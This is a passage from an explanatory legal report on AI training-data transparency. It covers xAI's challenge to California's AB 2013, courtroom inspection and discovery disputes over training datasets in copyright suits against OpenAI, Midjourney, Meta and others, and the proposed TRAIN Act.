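Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between AI products. He wrote that he might be inclined to uphold it under *Zauderer*, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. *Central Hudson* is harder for the state to pass, but even under that test he found only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

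He was unconvinced by xAI's argument that the disclosures are useless to consumers. He suggested that someone might reasonably want to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical data before relying on it. But he left open whether high-level summaries would help with important decisions. The summaries posted so far give some reason for doubt, since a description like "public internet data" doesn't show whether a model was trained on medical literature. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful to consumers, which would strengthen California's free speech defense, but it would also make them more likely to reveal a trade secret.

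xAI's vagueness claim causes a similar problem for xAI. The company argues that it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, and that developers will disclose too much to be safe. The judge thought the list of topics was probably clear enough, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. But if xAI really cannot tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard for it to show that the law requires its secrets.

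### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. In its opening brief in May it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law concerns "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and that xAI still had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect.

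Two of the briefs supporting California focus on free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, asks the court to apply *Zauderer* and compares the required summary to an ingredient label. If the court applies *Zauderer*, xAI's "distinct possibility" of success would shrink considerably.

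The comparison with a label works well for the names of ingredients, but it does not settle the takings claim. Massachusetts also tried to require disclosure of a product's ingredients, and it lost in *Reilly*. The coalition's examples of people who need the information also call for different levels of detail. An artist who wants to know whether a developer pays for its data could learn something from a statement about licensing. A parent worried that a chatbot was trained on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material would need the dataset's name.

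CAIDP also argues that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. AB 2013 partly addresses this by requiring developers to say whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had pressed the same weakness in its Supreme Court brief, arguing that on the reasoning in *Stolfi*, a state could force Hermès to tell consumers how it chooses who can buy a Birkin bag, since they might like to know. AB 2013's wording makes the question harder for California, because a summary must include the 12 topics but is "not limited to" them.

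The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but the court's reasoning could affect laws well beyond California. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's arguments for narrowing *Zauderer*, if accepted, would call many proposed AI transparency laws into question.

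### Writing disclosure laws that survive

Musser expects more takings challenges as disclosure laws become more detailed. He makes four proposals for legislators, and stresses that they are ways to manage risk, not predictions of what courts will do.

He would like legislators to stop treating transparency as the default answer to every problem with AI. A state worried about discrimination could set a numerical standard for a model's results, or rely on existing liability rules, without asking what is in the training data. This works less well for an author who complains that a company copied her book, because she needs to find out whether it did. The rebuttable presumption of use proposed in the European Parliament is closer to what he has in mind, because it can apply while the dataset stays secret.

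Musser suggests that a law requiring disclosure should make companies submit the information to the government to get some benefit, such as a licence, and should not promise to keep it secret. Under *Monsanto*, a company that submits information without such a promise has a weaker claim if the government later publishes it. Scholars disagree about how broadly this rule applies, and some think it would be unconstitutional to make a company give up its property in exchange for a licence. AB 2013 instead requires developers to publish the information themselves.

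States should also be ready to defend their laws in court, where they can argue that emergencies or public health justify taking property without compensation. Musser thinks this argument might cover the disclosure of safety tests. It would be harder to apply to a summary meant to help consumers choose a chatbot, since Massachusetts lost even in a case about tobacco, where the public health concern was clearer.

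His most useful suggestion for California is probably a procedure for claiming compensation. The First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it provided none. But in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court. If AB 2013 had a similar procedure, a court would be less likely to block the entire law, though California might have to pay for some of what it learned. A developer would have to tell the arbitrator which source or method was secret and what it was worth, which xAI has not yet done in court.

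## Access to training data in copyright lawsuits

Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding training data from an opponent in court than from the public. Publishing a list of sources reveals it to the developer's competitors, whereas in a lawsuit the developer can show the list to a few lawyers and experts who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other evidence. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. A privilege, such as the one for confidential legal advice, can keep a document from the other side altogether. Trade secrets have no such blanket protection, but a judge can restrict access to them with a protective order. The secrecy objection seldom keeps relevant training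 data out of a case, but it strongly affects who sees the data, where and on what terms.

### Inside an inspection

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* is a proposed class action by authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, who accuse OpenAI of copying their books to train its models. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on how the authors' representatives could inspect the training data. A magistrate judge adopted their agreement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let outsiders view its training data.

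The inspection takes place at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that reviewers must show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitor's log. They work on a secured computer with no internet or network access, and cannot bring in phones, cameras or computers. They may take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provides, but may not copy any training data into them. At the end of each day, the authors' lawyers copy their notes onto another device while OpenAI's representatives watch, according to a news report reposted in the forum thread *Open AI to show its work*.

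OpenAI accepted similar terms in October 2024 in lawsuits by The New York Times and other newspapers. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2024) requires the newspapers to name each visitor five business days ahead. OpenAI supplies a directory of the data in advance and search tools on the day. Visitors may note which files a search found and how many matches it produced. The newspapers can request a limited extract for a court filing, and OpenAI has seven business days to supply it or object. All of the data is labelled "attorneys' eyes only", which normally keeps evidence from the clients as well as the public.

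Under terms like these, a lawyer for the boiler manual's author could search the home-repair company's data for the manual's title and note which file contained it. The lawyer might also see how large the plumbers' archive was, but would not be allowed to tell a competitor.

Inspection can be slow and expensive. In a joint letter to the court in November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News reported that they had spent 27 person-days inspecting the data and were "nowhere near done". They had found millions of their works, but had lost many hours to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They wanted the judge to make OpenAI identify the works it had used. OpenAI replied that the data ran to several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, in which it could not easily find particular content either. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches by the newspapers' consultants,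 and said it had offered to run some searches for them. OpenAI attributed the inspection system to the volume of data, but that does not explain the rules about phones and notes, which serve only to keep the data confidential.

### The dispute over a full copy

The *Tremblay* authors also wanted a copy of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The dataset was apparently hard to navigate under the inspection rules, according to *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. The authors said the dataset contained web pages that "very likely" included their work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025) reports.

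OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) summarises the arguments. OpenAI called its offer a reasonable compromise, and said that producing everything would be burdensome and would expose the dataset on a less secure system. The authors suing OpenAI answered that a subset would not reveal every infringement. A 20,000-word threshold would include most complete novels but miss a short story or a chapter posted on a web page.

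In late January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to hand over the complete dataset. He also let OpenAI keep details such as the dataset's size and technical specifications under seal, and told the parties to file an updated security protocol. The authors' lawyers could therefore search for individual works without competitors seeing the figures that would probably interest them most.

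### Why the artists could not get Midjourney's other data

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a judge refused access to training data, but for reasons other than secrecy. Visual artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies over AI image generators. Their copyright claims against Midjourney concern datasets from LAION, an organisation that publishes lists of web addresses for images, one of them covering 5.85 billion. The artists asked for every dataset Midjourney had trained on, whether or not it came from LAION. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 27 June 2025 in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*.

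Midjourney had objected that the other datasets were irrelevant and that producing them would be overly burdensome. Judge Cisneros agreed that they were irrelevant, because the artists' copyright claims covered only works in the LAION datasets. The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that their works made up a tiny fraction of its training data, and that any copying was therefore fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying. She thought this was a misreading of the law, under which the relevant amount is how much of the artist's work the defendant took, not the work's share of the defendant's dataset. Since the artists had not shown that the data was relevant, she found that making Midjourney produce it would be disproportionate. She did not rely on trade secrecy for these findings.

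She noted that the artists could instead ask a targeted written question about the size of the other data and perhaps its sources. This would be awkward for developers, since the sizes and sources of datasets are what xAI most wants to hide from competitors. The artists may also renew their request if they can explain why the contents of the other datasets matter to Midjourney's fair use defence.

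Secrecy may still have affected the result indirectly. LAION's datasets are public, so anyone can check them for a particular image before suing. Only Midjourney and its suppliers can check its private data, which makes it hard for plaintiffs to write a complaint specific enough to justify requesting that data. Mealey's *Judge Affirms Limits On Dataset Discovery In AI Copyright Fight* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a California federal judge upheld another magistrate judge's order limiting discovery into training datasets. The judge observed that courts regularly impose such limits when requests exceed the complaint.

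Plaintiffs with a factual basis for a wider claim have obtained more discovery. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge held that authors were entitled to learn whether the data Meta used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, included parts of their works. Debevoise reports that he did not make Meta produce the raw data because its size made this too burdensome. In February 2026 a judge told Nvidia to answer written discovery on an amended complaint that covered more works, without waiting for a decision on its motion to dismiss (Mealey's, *Judge Says Nvidia May Not Avoid Discovery While Court Considers Stay*, 2026).

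### The expert who could not see the data

Confidentiality did decide a dispute in *Andersen* two weeks after the Midjourney ruling. The artists wanted to show the companies' most confidential material, including training data, to their expert Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Zhao leads the project that produced Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze subtly alters digital art so that AI models cannot accurately mimic the artist's style. Nightshade alters images so that models trained on them make mistakes, such as drawing a purse when asked for a cow.

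Judge Cisneros barred the disclosure on 14 July in her *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She weighed the risk of competitive harm against the artists' need for this particular expert to see the material. The protective order required the companies, as the parties opposing disclosure, to prove that the risk outweighed the need.

The artists replied that Zhao was a grant-funded academic who did not compete for the companies' customers. They said he would learn nothing useful for his research, because he could not tell from the training data whether a company had detected and removed Nightshade images. They also argued that his tools hurt only companies that misappropriate artists' work. The judge called that argument premature because the central issue in the lawsuit was whether the companies had misappropriated anything.

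She accepted Zhao's statements that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and that the companies' data would not help him develop them. But he had not agreed to stop making similar tools, and she thought he might use what he saw without meaning to. She found him to be in "functional competition" with the companies because his tools make their models less reliable. She also decided that other experts could offer the knowledge he had. One of his former students, Emily Wenger, was already serving as an expert in a similar case against Google.

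The artists asked the district judge, William Orrick, to overturn the ruling. In Stability AI's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025), the companies called source code and training data their "most sensitive trade secrets". They pointed out that during the dispute Zhao had co-written a paper on a new poisoning tool, Hemlock. In it, he and his co-authors complained about the lack of concrete information on a Stability AI model's training data. This is probably the companies' best evidence, because it suggests that the information would have been useful to him. The artists objected that restricting Zhao's research, even temporarily, would violate his First Amendment rights. The companies answered that the artists had already accepted a protective order that bars people who see such material from patent prosecution work for two years.

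On 29 August, Judge Orrick refused to overturn the ruling. In his *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), he acknowledged that the ruling "expands" the concept of a competitor but did not think it misapplied the law. He considered the potential harm readily apparent, even without declarations from the companies. Zhao can still testify, as long as he does not see the confidential material.

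The risk of data poisoning fits poorly with the definition of a trade secret, but the *Andersen* judges could consider it because they were applying a protective order and did not have to decide whether the data met that definition. The result seems reasonable if the artists can find another expert. But the judge accepted that there are few independent experts, and the ruling makes it easier for developers to keep some of their best-informed critics away from the evidence.

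### What a protective order proves

xAI argues in its challenge to California's law that such protective orders show training data to be a trade secret. Many of them cannot show this, because the parties agreed on them and no judge decided the question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another lawsuit by authors, the two sides signed a *Joint Stipulation* (2025) that labels all training data made available for inspection "highly confidential". Either side may challenge the label later, and it stays only until Anthropic withdraws it or the court rules against it. OpenAI's agreement with the newspapers has much the same clause.

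Protective orders also cover information that may not be a trade secret. Rule 26 lets judges protect other confidential research and commercial information, and they can also use protective orders to protect privacy. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protective order in that case among the safeguards for users' privacy, a purpose that does not depend on the logs being OpenAI's trade secrets.

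The contested rulings help xAI a little more, because they are some evidence that training data can be commercially sensitive. Judge Illman sealed details that OpenAI considers proprietary, and both judges in *Andersen* accepted that disclosure to Zhao could harm the companies. But xAI needs to identify a particular secret that California's law would expose. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that nonprofits or researchers compiled a number of the datasets in these lawsuits and share them freely online, so these are not secret.

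### What discovery has revealed

Discovery has revealed much more about OpenAI's sources than its public statements did. Advanced Television quotes OpenAI as saying it trained on "large, publicly available datasets that include copyrighted works", and reports that the company stopped disclosing its materials in 2023 to keep an advantage over competitors. In *Tremblay*, the authors suing OpenAI say it produced two training datasets, called LibGen 1 and 2, that contain pirated copies of their books.

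LibGen (Library Genesis) is a "shadow library" that offers pirated books for free. Anyone can download books from it, so "publicly available" may be literally true of such a source, but an author could not have learned from that phrase that OpenAI had used a shadow library. A competitor also seems unlikely to gain much from learning the name of such a well-known site.

Authors suing OpenAI in New York also want to know why it deleted two other datasets, Books1 and Books2, in 2022. They contend OpenAI employees made both from Library Genesis, according to Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI must produce internal communications that could be infringement smoking gun*. Legal Reader quotes Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's finding that OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason for the deletion and later claimed its reasons were privileged.

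Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about deleting Library Genesis material and expanding its collection of books. In November she also ordered it to produce its in-house lawyers' communications about the deleted datasets, but a district judge set that order aside in February 2026, according to Konnath's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI could thus use legal privilege to keep evidence from the authors entirely, whereas trade secrecy had not allowed it to do so with the datasets themselves.

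Discovery also revealed that Meta had used peer-to-peer file-sharing, and in December 2025 authors suing the company asked to add a claim about it.

### Getting an answer without suing

Rights-holders object that they get access to training data only after they sue. An author first needs grounds for suspicion. The *Tremblay* plaintiffs, for example, pointed to ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels. The author then needs money for lawyers and experts. Large newspapers can pay for weeks of inspection, but someone who wrote a boiler manual probably can't. The lawyers' findings would usually stay under seal, so another author whose work is in the same archive would have to start again.

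Developers reply that they have put considerable effort into making inspection possible, and that plaintiffs agreed to the confidentiality terms. OpenAI told the New York court that it had built a dedicated inspection system and that several other groups of plaintiffs had used it smoothly. This partly answers complaints about how inspections work, but an author still has to sue before she can inspect the data.

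The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would give copyright owners a subpoena similar to the one used in internet piracy cases, according to Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025). Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), a summary from the bill's lead sponsor, argues that copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm whether AI companies used their works.

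The US Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, without a judge first assessing her evidence. The developer would have to give her copies of the works it had used, or records that identify them with certainty. She could ask only about her own works and use the answer only to protect her rights, and she could not pass the records on without authorisation. A court could penalise her for asking in bad faith. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it showed otherwise.

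A competitor would learn very little from this process unless it owned works in the dataset or someone broke the confidentiality rule. The bill has no exception for trade secrets. However, it adopts the federal rules on enforcing subpoenas as far as practicable, and those rules let a judge cancel or narrow a subpoena that would expose a trade secret. A developer could therefore probably still object, but only to disclosing particular records.

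The difficulty of searching the data is a more serious problem. The newspapers' claims against OpenAI alone cover nearly 20 million works, and OpenAI says it cannot easily find specific content in its data. The bill would shift much of the searching from copyright owners to developers. Developers would have a strong reason to keep searchable records, because a developer that could not answer would risk the presumption of copying.

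Welch reintroduced the bill in July 2025 with three senators from both parties. Two representatives introduced it in the House in January 2026, and BillTrack50 lists its referral to the House Judiciary Committee as the last action there. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill was still a proposal in late November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
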